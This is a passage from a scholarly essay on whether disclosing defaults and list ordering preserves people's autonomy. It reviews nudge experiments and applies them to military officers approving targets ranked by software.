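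One of Levy's examples is a study in which lung specialists read a description of a patient. When the decision was theirs, 54% ordered a CT scan. When they read that somebody had already ordered the scan but that it had not yet been done, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers considered the earlier order irrelevant because the patient's condition should decide the matter. Levy replies that another qualified doctor's decision is evidence about the patient's condition. An approver who sees that a competent team has already nominated C is in much the same position.

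Seeing a candidate ranked first can legitimately raise an approver's confidence by 20 points. Suppose that 40 in every 100 candidates of a certain kind are proper targets, and that a proper target is 2.25 times as likely as an improper one to be ranked first. Before seeing the rank, an approver should give odds of 40 to 60 that a candidate is a proper target. First place multiplies those odds by 2.25, making them 90 to 60, so the approver's confidence should rise from 40% to 60%.

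The same arithmetic shows a limit to the defence. The ranking is useful evidence to an approver who hasn't studied the inputs. If she has studied them, and the ranking contains nothing else, she has already counted the evidence. Counting it again would multiply the odds by 2.25 a second time and raise her estimate to 77%. The lung specialists could assume that the first doctor had seen the patient, whereas software that adds up three values uses no other information.

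The ranking may also leave out much of what the approver has to decide, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. If she accepts the ranking knowing how it works, that is therefore a stronger reason to call the selection hers than to call the approval hers.

The two sides disagree about fatigue. Saghai lists it among the things that make an influence hard to resist. Levy thinks a tired or distracted person should give more weight to testimony because she is temporarily less expert. That is sensible advice for a shopper, but an approver who follows it will rely on the ranking most at the end of a long shift, even though part of her job is to catch the ranking's mistakes.

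Levy thinks some nudges, such as bad defaults and misleading frames, threaten autonomy in the way lies do, by giving bad reasons to a person whose reasoning works properly. Parmer has a similar worry for a different reason: a designer can rely on a nudged person to guide herself towards the designer's ends because she can reason well. If a contractor tunes the weights so that the force gets through its list faster, a conscientious approver who takes first place to mean "most important" reasons well from a false premise. Disclosing the weights would help her, provided she can act on what she learns.

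### Why a known influence can be hard to subtract

Ballots are a difficult case for Levy's defence. Candidates at the top of a ballot gain a small advantage, and Levy cites an estimate that "donkey votes", which number the candidates from top to bottom, make up 0.7% of votes in Australia. Officials there draw the order by lot, so first place is no evidence of quality. Levy answers that voters probably take the order as an implicit recommendation, using a mechanism that normally tracks reasons but goes wrong here. He adds that the effect is strongest among voters who know little about the candidates, which suggests that people with good reasons to ignore the order do so.

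But an approver is often like a low-information voter. She may never have heard of C until it appeared on her screen. The misfire may continue even if someone tells her that the order is arbitrary. Levy accepts that an impression can survive the knowledge that it is false. He quotes the biologist Stephen Jay Gould on a probability puzzle in which a detailed description seems more likely than a less detailed one that includes it. Gould knew the right answer, but felt as if a little man in his head kept shouting the wrong one. Levy argues that a rational person can override such an impression.

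Gould could override his intuition and answer correctly because he knew from the laws of probability that a combination of two things can't be more likely than either of them alone. An approver has no such rule for working out what she would have thought of C if C had been third. She has only the impression she formed after reading C's file first, and she can't separate the effect of the file's contents from the effect of C's place in the list.

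Suppose an approver rates C, which was listed first, at 7 out of 10 and then learns that the order was arbitrary. She should lower the rating to 6 if first place added one point, but leave it at 7 if first place added nothing. She may also have read B's file with C's strengths in mind and marked B down for lacking them, in which case adjusting only C's rating would not repair the comparison. Trying harder gives her no new information about either effect.

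Asking the approver whether the order of the files swayed her is unlikely to help much. Christman stresses that little of a person is open to reflection at any time. He uses Thomas Hardy's Jude as an example of someone misled by his own reflection, because Jude mistakes his love for his cousin Sue for a friend's concern. An approver could be just as sincere and just as wrong when she says she judged each file on its merits. Some experiments on defaults have measured how free people report feeling, which is a separate question.

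Christman also rules out reflection when distorting factors guarantee its result. A ranked list falls far short of guaranteeing a result, but his reason for the condition still applies to a small degree, because the approver reviews the list's influence using judgements that the list helped to form.

### Three readings of a persisting effect

A ranking may still influence approvers after they are told how it works. They may have misunderstood the explanation, knowingly accepted the ranking, or been unable to correct for its influence. Under the accounts of authorship, whether the choice is their own depends on which of these happened.

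Approvers who did not understand the message have formed no view of the ranking logic, so they cannot have endorsed it in Frankfurt's sense. They might pass Christman's hypothetical test if they would have accepted the logic, and their decisions might happen to match the reasons, but the message would not be the cause of either. Approvers who knowingly accept a sound ranking do well on Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts, and on the third account if they could have set the ranking aside. Approvers who want to set it aside and cannot are like Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

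A person can also accept an influence that they are unable to resist. Frankfurt's willing addict is content with a craving that he could not resist if he tried. Similarly, an approver may be content to follow a good ranking but would be unable to resist its influence if it were bad. Her behaviour would not reveal this as long as the ranking stayed good. If somebody changed the weights and made the ranking worse, she might discover that she could not resist it, or she might still not notice.

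*Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) studies the equivalent problem in economic policy. A planner sees that people tend to keep a default but doesn't know whether this reflects a real preference or a mistake. Goldin and Reck found that, in a broad class of models, the planner can't determine the best policy without resolving this question. Depending on the answer, the best policy tends either to minimise the number of people who leave the default or to make people choose actively. Similarly, a force that finds a persisting effect can either leave a good ranking in view or have approvers assess candidates before they see the order.

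### A test with a sound rule and an irrelevant one

An experiment could separate these readings by disclosing different rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers show the same candidate and file to large groups of approvers. When the list is in random order and has no message, 40% approve the candidate. When the candidate is listed first, again with no message, 60% approve. When the candidate is listed first and a message correctly explains that the list runs from the strongest identification to the weakest, 58% approve.

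The retained effect is the share of the original influence that remains after disclosure:

retained effect = (approval when first, with disclosure − approval in random order) ÷ (approval when first, without disclosure − approval in random order)

The share of the effect that remains after disclosure is (58 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.9, so disclosure has removed only a tenth of it. This figure alone can't establish whether approvers skipped the message, found the rule convincing, or tried and failed to discount the order.

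The researchers therefore add a group that sees the candidate listed first because of an irrelevant rule, such as sorting by file number, and they tell this group the rule. The table shows two possible results.

| Position of the candidate | Message | Approval | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 40% | |
| First | None | 60% | |
| First | Sound rule | 58% | 0.9 |
| First | Irrelevant rule, result 1 | 42% | 0.1 |
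| First | Irrelevant rule, result 2 | 58% | 0.9 |

In the first result, approvers follow the order when the rule gives them a reason to and almost entirely stop when it doesn't, so they are judging the rule. The most likely explanation of the 0.9 under the sound rule is therefore that they knowingly accept the order. The result also shows that approvers can set the order aside, at least in the conditions of the experiment. In the second result, the content of the message makes no difference, so they are not judging the rule.

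The second result still leaves open whether approvers misunderstood the disclosure or understood it but could not correct for the list's influence. Researchers could ask them after the decision whether a candidate's place in the list indicated how well the software had identified it. If those who answer correctly still approve the candidate 58% of the time, misunderstanding is a poor explanation. But some of them may have understood and not cared, which researchers could test by rewarding accurate decisions. If the effect then shrinks, approvers were able to correct for the influence but had not bothered. If it persists despite the reward, and disappears when approvers rate each file before seeing the list, they probably cannot remove the influence by trying.

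An intermediate figure would be harder to interpret. Suppose the irrelevant rule gives 50%, a retained effect of 0.5. Every approver might have corrected halfway, or half of them might have corrected fully and the rest not at all. The first case would require a better procedure for everyone, and the second perhaps only better training for some. Researchers would need several decisions from each person to tell the two cases apart.

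The "share" given by the formula can also exceed 1 or fall below 0. If the message about the sound rule persuades approvers that first place means more than they had thought, approval could rise to 66%, a retained effect of 1.3. If the irrelevant rule makes them suspicious of whatever is ranked first, approval could fall to 34%, a retained effect of −0.3. These approvers have overcorrected, so the ranking still influences them, but in the opposite direction. Neither a low figure nor a high one therefore proves whether approvers control the decision.

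Small samples make the figure unreliable too. With 200 approvers in each group, the 18-point difference between 58% and 40% has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way. Even if the 20-point denominator were exact, the retained effect could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.4.

### Why the message also needs a random list

The comparison so far assumes that the message changes only how much the order influences approvers. The message might also change how they regard the software, or how readily they approve anything. To find out, the researchers need another group that receives the message and sees the list in random order.

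Suppose the message about the sound rule makes the whole system seem careful and professional, and 52% of people who read it beside a random list approve the candidate. The original formula compares 58% with 40% and counts all 18 points as the effect of the order, although 12 of them come from the message. Among people who received the message, moving the candidate to first place raised approval by only 6 points, from 52% to 58%, so the retained effect is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3. Disclosure has greatly weakened the influence of the order, but the message itself now raises approval and replaces much of that influence.

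The error can run the other way. Learning that a targeting aid sorts by file number might make approvers doubt everything about it, so that only 28% approve the candidate in a random list. If 42% approve it in first place, that position has still added 14 points, and the retained effect is 0.7. The original formula gives 0.1, which makes approvers seem to have set the order aside when they had mostly become more reluctant to approve in general.

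The corrected formula therefore compares groups that have read the same message:

retained effect = (approval when first, with message − approval in random order, with message) ÷ (approval when first, without message − approval in random order, without message)

The message "This list runs from the firmest identification to the weakest" is false when the list is random, and approvers who notice will stop trusting the experiment. The researchers could truthfully tell both groups that the software normally sorts by firmness of identification and that some lists in the study appear in a different order. But first place on the list would then be weaker evidence of a firm identification than it is on a real screen, so even a perfectly rational approver would follow the ranking less.

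## Experiments on disclosed defaults

Nearly all experiments on disclosed nudges follow the same plan. Researchers set up a choice, preselect an option for some participants, and show some of these people a short message about the preselection. Bovens conjectured that nudges work best when people are unaware of them. If so, people who read the message should keep the preselected option less often. Michaelsen (2024) reviewed the results in *Transparency and nudging* and found that people who read the message usually keep the option about as often as those who don't see one.

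The participants learned far less than an approver would need to know about a targeting aid. Researchers typically told them that one option was preselected, the purpose of the preselection, or that people tend to stick with preselected options. Nobody explained how software had weighed evidence to select the option. Of the six disclosures an approver could receive, these messages come closest to the warning that the way options are presented itself influences people's choices.

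### Two versions of an end-of-life form

An advance directive records which treatments a person would want if they became too ill to say. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times* to fill in a hypothetical one online. (The paper gives the sample as 758 people in one place and 1,027 in another.) Participants first chose an overall goal, such as relieving pain or living as long as possible, and then decided on each of five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube. The researchers had already ticked the answers that favoured comfort on some forms, chosen at random, and the answers that favoured prolonging life on the rest. Some participants learned this before they started, and some only after they had finished.

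Without a warning, an average of 46.9% chose comfort for each treatment when comfort was the default and 30.2% when prolonging life was, so the default shifted choices by 16.7 percentage points. Among people who read the warning first, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a gap of 9.5 points. Using the opposite default in place of the random list in the earlier formula, the retained effect is 9.5 divided by 16.7, or 0.57. The warning may therefore have removed nearly half of the effect. It also seems to have made people more willing to decide, since the share who left a treatment to someone else's judgement fell from over 28% to about 22%.

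This warning pointed out the default and also explained that the study had two groups, whose forms had opposite answers ticked. More than half of the default's effect remained, even though people who understood the warning could not reasonably take the ticks as medical advice, just as an approver has no reason to follow a list sorted by file number.

Some of the default's effect remained after the default was removed. All participants then completed a second form with nothing ticked, knowing by then that the first form had come in two versions. Those who had only just found out still chose comfort 11 percentage points more often if their first form had favoured it. They had to enter every answer afresh, so saving a click doesn't explain the difference. Loewenstein and colleagues think the default may have changed how people thought about the treatments, but they also allow that people may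 have been too lazy to think again or may have wanted to be consistent.

The default made no clear difference to people's choice of overall goal, with about 80% of each group choosing comfort. The participants were well educated and about 50 years old on average, and many had probably settled that question already. De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021), in *Nudgeability*, conclude from a wider review that nudges have little effect on people who already prefer a different option. An approver comparing C with B for the first time is more like someone who has never thought about dialysis.

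### Tenants who resisted the landlord but not the default

In some experiments, disclosure barely weakened the default. In *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016) offered free hot chocolate to 210 adults at a Midwestern US university. Some saw a sign saying it came with whipped cream unless they declined it, and others saw a sign saying it came without cream unless they asked for it. Everyone took the cream when it was the default, and 6% took it when it wasn't. When a second sign explained the default and the reason for it, the figures were 90% and 2%. The retained effect is the 88-point gap with disclosure divided by the 94-point gap without it, or 0.94.

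Most people care little about cream on a free drink, so they may not have bothered to resist that default. Steffel and colleagues therefore also tested defaults that people might want to resist. They asked 779 online participants to imagine renting a flat with 14 possible upgrades, each adding a few dollars to the rent. Some participants could remove upgrades that were already included, while others had to add them. The upgrades were either "green", such as a programmable thermostat, or "premium", such as brushed-steel appliances. People saw the premium upgrades as serving the landlord's business more than society.

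Tenants took an average of 8.76 upgrades when these were included by default and 4.49 when they were not. Disclosing the default left that gap intact, but tenants who read the message took fewer premium upgrades (4.88 instead of 6.12), while the number of green upgrades hardly changed (7.85 instead of 7.71). The drop in premium upgrades occurred whether or not upgrades were included by default. To undo the default's effect, tenants would have had to take fewer upgrades when these were included and more when they were not.

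Steffel and colleagues interpret this as resistance to the landlord. In their view, tenants saw what the landlord wanted and held back, but didn't know how to correct for the default itself. The wording of the messages also allows a simpler explanation. Both versions mentioned "higher rent", and the version for tenants who had to add upgrades presented the arrangement as a way of not nudging them towards luxury. A reminder of the price would reduce the number of premium upgrades under either default. On either explanation, tenants acted on the message, and the default kept its effect.

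In a further experiment with 817 people, the landlord openly wanted tenants to choose energy-saving upgrades, either to help the environment or to get a tax break. Tenants chose fewer upgrades when the motive was the tax break (7.85 against 8.91), but this selfish motive did not make disclosure any better at reducing the default's effect. Across four of Steffel and colleagues' experiments, the default effect averaged 1.16 standard deviations without disclosure and 1.29 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

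They conclude that people lack the ability to correct for a default, not just the motivation. They argue that if motivation were the obstacle, a self-serving landlord should have given the tenants enough of it. That inference would be stronger if the tenants had been spending their own money on a real flat. People who would lose nothing by keeping an unwanted upgrade have little reason to work out how the form influenced them.

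### Messages that weaken a default and messages that strengthen it

In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each. The students could keep the money or give part of it to a fund that buys and retires European carbon permits. One group saw an empty box for entering an amount. The four default groups saw a button for giving €8 and another for choosing a different amount. Three of these groups also read a message. One message warned that the preselected value might influence their decision, another explained that it was there to encourage higher contributions, and a third did both.

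Students with the empty box gave €1.67 on average, and those with the undisclosed default gave €3.24. The warning about influence lowered the average to €2.49. The average was €2.92 with the explanation of the purpose and €2.85 with the combined message. With the warning alone, 7% gave exactly the default of €8, compared with 20% when there was no message.

Only the group warned about influence failed to differ from the empty-box group at the usual 5% level, but this does not show that its warning worked and the others didn't, because the default groups did not differ reliably from one another. With about 45 people in each group, the €0.75 difference between the undisclosed default and the default with that warning has a margin of error of nearly €1.30 either way. The whole effect of the default was only €1.57, so the warning might have removed all of it or none.

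A clearer decline appears in *Do nudges crowd out prosocial behavior?* (2021), an online experiment on charity in which Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög tested three kinds of nudge on 1,098 people. According to Michaelsen's review, disclosing a default cut the share who gave away part of a 50-cent bonus from 62% to 50%. Disclosing a social norm or a moral appeal made no difference. Michaelsen found no other real-stakes experiment on defaults in which disclosure reduced the default's effect.

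Calculating the retained effect from those two percentages also requires knowing how many people would have donated without a default. If 40% would have donated, the default's effect would have fallen from 22 points to 10, a retained effect of 0.45. If only 20% would have donated, it would have fallen from 42 points to 30, a retained effect of 0.71.

Some messages had the opposite result. Paunov, Wänke and Vogel tested three of them in *Ethical defaults* (2019), an online experiment with 311 participants, 265 of whom remained after the researchers excluded people who failed a check on what they had read. Participants chose how long a study to take part in and would be paid for five minutes whatever they chose. The researchers preselected "5 to 7 min", an option that took more of participants' time for no extra money. Of those with a free choice, 22.2% took the longer study, compared with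 49.1% when it was the undisclosed default. The share was 60.4% when the researchers explained how defaults affect people in general, 83.6% when they stated the behaviour they hoped for, and 85.4% when they gave their reason for wanting it.

The table compares the effects in these experiments. The first two experiments used opposite defaults and gave comparable messages with each. The others compared every default group with people who were given neither a default nor a message.

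| Experiment and outcome | Content of the message | Default effect without message | Default effect with message | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loewenstein and colleagues, choosing comfort | Two groups, opposite defaults | 16.7 points | 9.5 points | 0.57 |
| Steffel and colleagues, taking whipped cream | The default and its purpose | 94 points | 88 points | 0.94 |
| Bruns and colleagues, climate donations | Possible influence | €1.57 | €0.82 | 0.52 |
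| | Purpose | €1.57 | €1.25 | 0.80 |
| | Influence and purpose | €1.57 | €1.18 | 0.75 |
| *Ethical defaults*, taking the longer study | How defaults work | 26.9 points | 38.2 points | 1.42 |
| | The behaviour hoped for | 26.9 points | 61.4 points | 2.28 |
| | The reason for it | 26.9 points | 63.2 points | 2.35 |

### When the message does the nudging

The retained effect of 2.35 is more likely to mean that people responded to the message itself than that disclosure more than doubled the power of the default. Michaelsen calls a default with a disclosure a "double nudge", since the message may influence choices through its tone, its timing or the impression it gives of the sender, whether or not anyone understands the default better. The 2019 experiment had no group that read a message without a default, but Paunov and colleagues later measured the separate effect of one of its messages. Michaelsen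 reports that the message changed choices slightly more than the default did, and that the two together changed them even more. Researchers could detect the error of attributing a message's effect to the default by including a group that sees a message and a random list.

The participants also had another reason to comply. The default option helped the researchers, and the message made clear that they wanted that help. Michaelsen points out that most such experiments use online panels, whose members depend on researchers to approve their work and sometimes to pay them. In one message from this literature, researchers told participants that keeping the default would guarantee the success of the research. A person who complied after reading that may have understood the default perfectly, ignored it, and chosen the option because the researchers wanted it.

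How people view the sender matters even when the information is the same. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments, with about 360 people in all, that again preselected a slightly longer study than participants would be paid for. Everyone who received a disclosure read the same explanation of the default's purpose, but some were also told that the law required the disclosure, and others that the researchers had volunteered it.

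| Share choosing the default | No disclosure | Required disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 60.7% | 56.7% | 94.3% |
| Second experiment | 44.4% | 52.5% | 71.4% |

The voluntary message in the first experiment was also larger and more brightly framed, so the first row overstates the effect of volunteering the information. In the second experiment, both messages were equally prominent, and about four in five people in each disclosure group could identify the purpose of the default. The groups still complied at different rates, probably because people thought better of researchers who had volunteered the information. A military force would usually disclose a list's logic because a rule required it. If these results carried over, approvers would be unlikely to follow the list more readily just because the force had disclosed its logic, although they might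 if the list's makers seemed especially candid.

A field experiment on standing desks shows how much else can change when researchers disclose a nudge. In *Defaults at Work*, Celis, Dirix and colleagues (2025) studied 149 employees with height-adjustable desks in eight departments of a Belgian government organisation. In some departments, the lead researcher raised every desk after nine each evening without telling anyone. Camera recordings showed that the share of people present who were standing rose from 1.82% to 4.93%.

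After a week's break, the researchers explained the nudge to these departments by email and raised the desks again. Standing rose to 11.25% in the departments that received no other help and to 18.80% in those where staff also had a health coaching session. Coaching without raised desks made no reliable difference.

Celis and colleagues credit disclosure with the rise from 4.93% to 11.25%, but the design can't separate its effect from those of two other changes. The disclosed phase came second in the same departments, so staff had already had a week to get used to raised desks. In that phase, the researchers also taped a sign to each desk asking people to leave it at standing height. No department got a second week of secretly raised desks, or raised desks with an explanation but no request. The experiment does illustrate how undisclosed influence can affect a workplace. During the secret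 week, three employees formally complained of bullying. One theory was that the cleaners were staging a passive-aggressive strike over full waste bins, and another blamed the marketing department.

### The pooled estimate

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Of these, 55 concerned behaviour and the rest concerned perceptions, reactions and intentions. On average, disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones (Hedges' *g* = 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. If half of people kept an undisclosed default, a *g* of 0.12 would mean that about 55% kept a disclosed one. Disclosure had no reliable effect on the other outcomes.

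The interval around the average effect of 0.12 only just excludes zero, and the estimate depends on the method of analysis. Smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits of disclosure, which can happen when researchers mainly publish striking results. Two corrections that estimate what a perfectly precise experiment would find gave −0.09 (−0.27 to 0.08) and −0.04 (−0.13 to 0.06), and both intervals include zero. A third correction, which models the chance that a result gets published, raised the estimate to 0.40 (0.16 to 0.63). Bruns, Fillon and colleagues mention evidence that this last method does better when results vary a lot between experiments, as they do here. Still, the average deserves little weight when reasonable corrections give estimates in opposite directions.

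The positive result also comes largely from one group of studies. The average effect was 0.05 or less for environmental, health and charitable choices, but 0.23 for the remaining category, "other". In several of the "other" experiments, the message explicitly asked people to help the researchers. Experiments with preregistered plans had an average effect of 0.04, compared with 0.16 for the rest, though that difference could be chance.

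The most relevant analysis of whether nudges keep their effect when disclosed uses only experiments that included a group with no nudge. This lets researchers compare how far disclosed and undisclosed nudges move people from what they would otherwise have chosen. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two. This result removes most of the support for the idea that disclosure strengthens nudges, though it doesn't prove that the effects are equal.

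The pooled data are more informative about the claim that disclosure destroys a nudge. Celis and colleagues cite an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations for defaults. The largest loss in any of the corrected intervals is 0.27, which would leave 0.35, a little over half of the original effect. This is only a rough guide because it mixes averages from different sets of experiments, but it suggests that the usual short message leaves much of a typical default's effect in place.

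Defaults supplied 103 of the 117 effects (88%). A few research teams produced much of the literature. Only two effects came from field settings; both concerned food, and they averaged 0.02. Anyone who applies the pooled estimate to a ranked list of targets therefore assumes that position in a list works like a preselected option, and that officers on duty respond like members of an online panel.

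### What people noticed and understood

A disclosure that nobody takes in would leave a default's effect unchanged, but that result wouldn't show whether understanding the disclosure makes a difference. Researchers have seldom checked whether participants took the disclosure in. When they have, according to Michaelsen, often only about half of participants or fewer correctly answered a simple multiple-choice question about it. This happened in some studies by Wachner and colleagues and some by Michaelsen's own group. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of people noticed that an option was preselected, and almost 60% did when a message pointed it out.

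Awareness can also be high without disclosure. Michaelsen cites a study by Dhingra and colleagues in which 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had mentioned, and most of them recognised it as an attempt to influence them. The "transparent" and "covert" groups in an experiment may therefore know much the same thing. Michaelsen accepts that people generally keep following a nudge when it is disclosed to them, but thinks the evidence is much weaker on what they do once they are actually aware of the nudge.

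Even so, misunderstanding can't fully explain why defaults keep their effect after disclosure. If half of the participants understood a disclosure and completely discounted the default, while the rest followed it as before, the retained effect would be 0.5. If only a quarter understood and another quarter guessed the right answer, it would be 0.75. Many experiments detected no loss. Unless they were all too small to detect a real decline, people who understood the disclosure must also have kept following the default.

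Experiments in which more participants understood the disclosure had similar results. In Steffel and colleagues' experiment with green and premium upgrades, 95% of participants identified which amenities were standard, and excluding the other 5% did not change the results. In Paunov and colleagues' second experiment, a required disclosure raised the share who could identify the default's purpose from 50% to about 80%, and the share who chose the default went from 44.4% to 52.5%. People can know a default's purpose without understanding how it affects their own judgement, but most of these disclosures were meant to convey no more than the purpose.

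Disclosure also does not seem to make people feel less free. Studies by Wachner and colleagues and by Michaelsen and colleagues found that it did not change people's ratings of their own autonomy or their satisfaction with the choice. De Ridder and colleagues write that people who read about a hypothetical nudge expected it to harm their autonomy, while people who encountered the same nudge did not report any loss.

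The unchanged rating is weak evidence, because someone who knowingly accepted the default would report feeling free, and so would someone who never noticed it. But other ratings did change. When the landlord explained the default before tenants chose instead of afterwards, the tenants judged the arrangement more ethical (4.98 versus 4.42 on a seven-point scale) and were more willing to deal with the landlord again. The default still influenced their choices just as strongly. In a headquarters, the equivalent would be a disclosure that made officers think better of a contractor without making them less dependent on its ranking.

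### Writing down reasons before choosing

Steffel and colleagues did find a way to weaken the default. They gave everyone the usual disclosure about the flat and asked some people, before choosing, to "jot down a brief note" on why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each amenity. People who wrote no notes took 8.46 upgrades when these were included by default and 4.07 when they were not, a gap of 4.39. Writing the notes reduced the gap by almost half, to 2.38.

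Writing 14 notes is tedious, which may have distorted the comparison. The statistics in the paper imply that about 280 people were in the group with notes and about 400 in the other, although the researchers had assigned people at random. If many gave up on the notes, those who finished may have been unusually patient or interested, and perhaps already less prone to follow a default.

The next experiment largely avoids this problem because all 390 participants wrote notes, either before or after choosing, and the two groups were almost equal in size. The gap was 1.97 upgrades for those who wrote first and 3.49 for those who wrote afterwards, so the timing of the notes mattered. Steffel and colleagues also asked participants to classify their own reasons. The balance of reasons favoured the default slightly less among those who wrote first. This evidence is weaker because the difference fell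 short of the usual standard of significance and people who write notes after choosing may be justifying their choice.

In a follow-up, Steffel and colleagues made some participants consider their preferences for at least a minute before choosing. These participants spent longer on the task, but the default was as strong as before. The contrast suggests that people need a reason to look at the alternative. Otherwise they may spend the extra minute thinking of more arguments for the default.

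A rule that approvers must wait 60 seconds before pressing the key would be easy to write, but on this evidence it would do little. A rule that they must first record the case for and against each candidate is more promising. It might work better for approvers than for tenants, because an approver could write an assessment before seeing the ranking, while the tenants already knew which version was the default when they wrote their notes. But this would take time that approvers of fleeting targets may not have, and about half of the default's effect remained in the experiments with notes.

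### Which explanation fits, and for whom

These experiments do not support a single explanation for why a default's effect persists after disclosure. Where the default was a small favour to a researcher, the best explanation is that people knowingly accepted it. Most noticed the default, many could name its purpose, and a stated reason made them more likely to go along. They may have accepted it more for the sake of the person asking than for the merits of the option.

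Difficulty in correcting for the default better explains the results with the end-of-life forms and the imaginary flats. Loewenstein and colleagues' warning removed any reason to treat the default as advice, yet more than half of the default's effect remained. Steffel and colleagues' tenants responded to the disclosure but didn't undo the default's effect, and writing down reasons helped while extra time did not. Neither team paid people for choosing well, so we can't tell whether people were unable to correct or didn't think it worth the trouble. Misunderstanding probably contributed to the results of many of the other experiments, and it is hard to rule out where nobody tested comprehension.

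An officer differs from these participants in ways that could make a disclosed default either weaker or stronger. Michaelsen thinks people may tolerate a disclosed nudge because they have so little to lose, as when they give away part of a 50-cent bonus. Bruns and colleagues' students faced a larger sacrifice, and their default kept at least some of its effect after most of the messages, but €8 is still far less than what is at stake in a decision to attack. An officer who will have to answer for a strike has a much stronger motive to look beyond the ranking. Training may also have given the officer firm standards, which seem to make people less susceptible to nudges. On the other hand, an officer may have to decide at the end of a night shift, as few tenants choosing amenities do, and fatigue could make the default harder to resist.

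Most of these choices also have no correct answer. A person who gives €3 to a climate fund has not made a mistake, whether or not a default influenced the amount, so the experiments can show that choices changed but rarely that they got worse. But an approver can be wrong to judge that C is a proper target, so researchers would need tasks in which some recommendations are known to be bad to find out whether disclosure helps approvers catch them.

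Michaelsen thinks participants' wish to please the researcher limits what we can learn from these experiments about public policy, because citizens don't have that relationship with their government. But officers do depend on the approval of the people who give them their tools, so a similar wish could lead them to follow a disclosed list more closely.

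## Experiments on disclosed list order and warnings of bias

Experiments on list order resemble the use of a targeting aid more closely than experiments on defaults do, though few of them involve disclosure. To measure the effect of position alone, researchers need to randomize the list, because a good ranking puts the best items first and people would choose many of those wherever they appeared.

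### What position does in a random list

The travel site Expedia once showed some customers hotels in random order. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analysed 166,036 searches, about a third of them with random lists. In those lists, a hotel in the top five places was 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than a comparable hotel below twentieth place. That is a large advantage, since the average hotel had a 4.4% chance of a click. The advantage shrank to 2.7 points for places six to ten and 0.8 points for places 16 to 20.

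Once people had clicked on a hotel, its position made no measurable difference to whether they booked it. The order affected which hotels they examined, but apparently not what they thought of them afterward. With Expedia's usual ranking, however, people were more likely to book the higher hotels they clicked on, presumably because the site had put better matches there. Similarly, if a force found in its own records that approvers accepted the top candidate most often, it couldn't tell from the records alone whether they did so because of the candidate's position or because it was the strongest.

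Position can influence people in two ways: they may stop early because looking further down a list takes effort, and they may take a high position as a sign of quality. Ursu tried to separate these using advertisements for unnamed discount hotels, which often occupied fifth place and pushed the fifth-ranked hotel down to sixth. The hotel's rank among the named hotels stayed the same, but its chance of a click fell by about two percentage points. Ursu concludes that position influences people through the effort of searching. Even a small effort seems to matter, as Ursu values the average effect of position at $2.64, or $1.92 in the published version of *The Power of Rankings*.

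The advertisement test is good evidence that effort matters, but it doesn't rule out that people also infer quality from position. Some people may have clicked on the advertisement instead, and the data did not include those clicks. Other evidence suggests that people respond to what they think a listing means. Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), in *Advertising Disclosures*, changed the label above search engine advertisements to "Paid Advertisements". Users who saw this label clicked on 25% fewer advertisements than those who saw "Sponsored links", and 27% fewer than those who saw "Ads". A new label doesn't make an advertisement harder to reach, so it must have changed what people thought of the advertisements.

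Disclosure is more likely to correct a mistaken inference than to make up for a lack of time. An approver with time to read only one file will probably read the top one, even after learning that the order is arbitrary.

### Disclosed orders in shops

The Food Standards Agency's *Testing the impact of overt and covert ordering interventions on sustainable consumption* (2023) describes the most direct test of a disclosed ranking, a trial in an online supermarket that researchers built for it. They asked 1,842 people to shop for a dinner for two by choosing one of six products in each of six categories, such as soup, pizza and tea. Ten winners of a prize draw would receive the food they had chosen. One group saw the products in random order. The other two groups, 1,219 people in total, saw them in order of carbon footprint, lowest first. One of these two groups also read a statement at the top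 of every page explaining the order and saying it was meant to make sustainable choices easier.

People picked one of the three most sustainable products 59.5% of the time with random order, 58.8% with the undisclosed carbon order and 59.6% with the disclosed one. The trial was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference. Since the order had no detectable effect, disclosure had nothing to weaken. The formula for the retained effect would divide 0.1 by −0.7 and give −0.14, which is meaningless. Michaelsen's review correctly counts this trial among those in which disclosure made no difference, but the trial provides little evidence about lists whose order does influence people.

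Only 19.5% of the people who saw the message could say afterwards that the products were in order of sustainability, compared with 3.9% of those who saw the same order without a message. The share was 34.2% on desktop computers and 14.2% on phones. Those who answered correctly chose somewhat more sustainable products, which could mean that the message worked when people read it. But the few who guessed the order without a message showed a similar, though inconclusive, tendency. Perhaps shoppers who care about the environment are more likely to notice such an order.

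A list of six familiar products is easy to look through, and most screens showed four of them without scrolling. Other food experiments have found that order matters. In *Choice architecture promotes sustainable choices in online food-delivery apps* (2024), moving low-carbon meals up the menu cut the average order's carbon footprint by 12%. Koutoukidis and colleagues (2019), discussed in the Food Standards Agency report, sorted groceries by saturated fat, and the share of energy from saturated fat fell from 25.7% to 20.7%. Some shoppers said they wanted healthier food and had noticed it at the top. They seem to have understood the order without a disclosure and used it on purpose.

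Two studies tested food placement in real shops. Kroese, Marchiori and de Ridder (2016) moved healthy snacks next to the till at a train station, and Michaelsen reports that disclosure did not change the result. *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away* (Cheung, Gillebaart and colleagues, 2019) studied a food counter in a Dutch hospital. It sold 90 pieces of fruit in a normal week, when the fruit was kept behind the counter. It sold 156 in a week when the fruit was beside the till, and 164 in a later week when the fruit also had a sign beside it that read "We help you make healthy choices".

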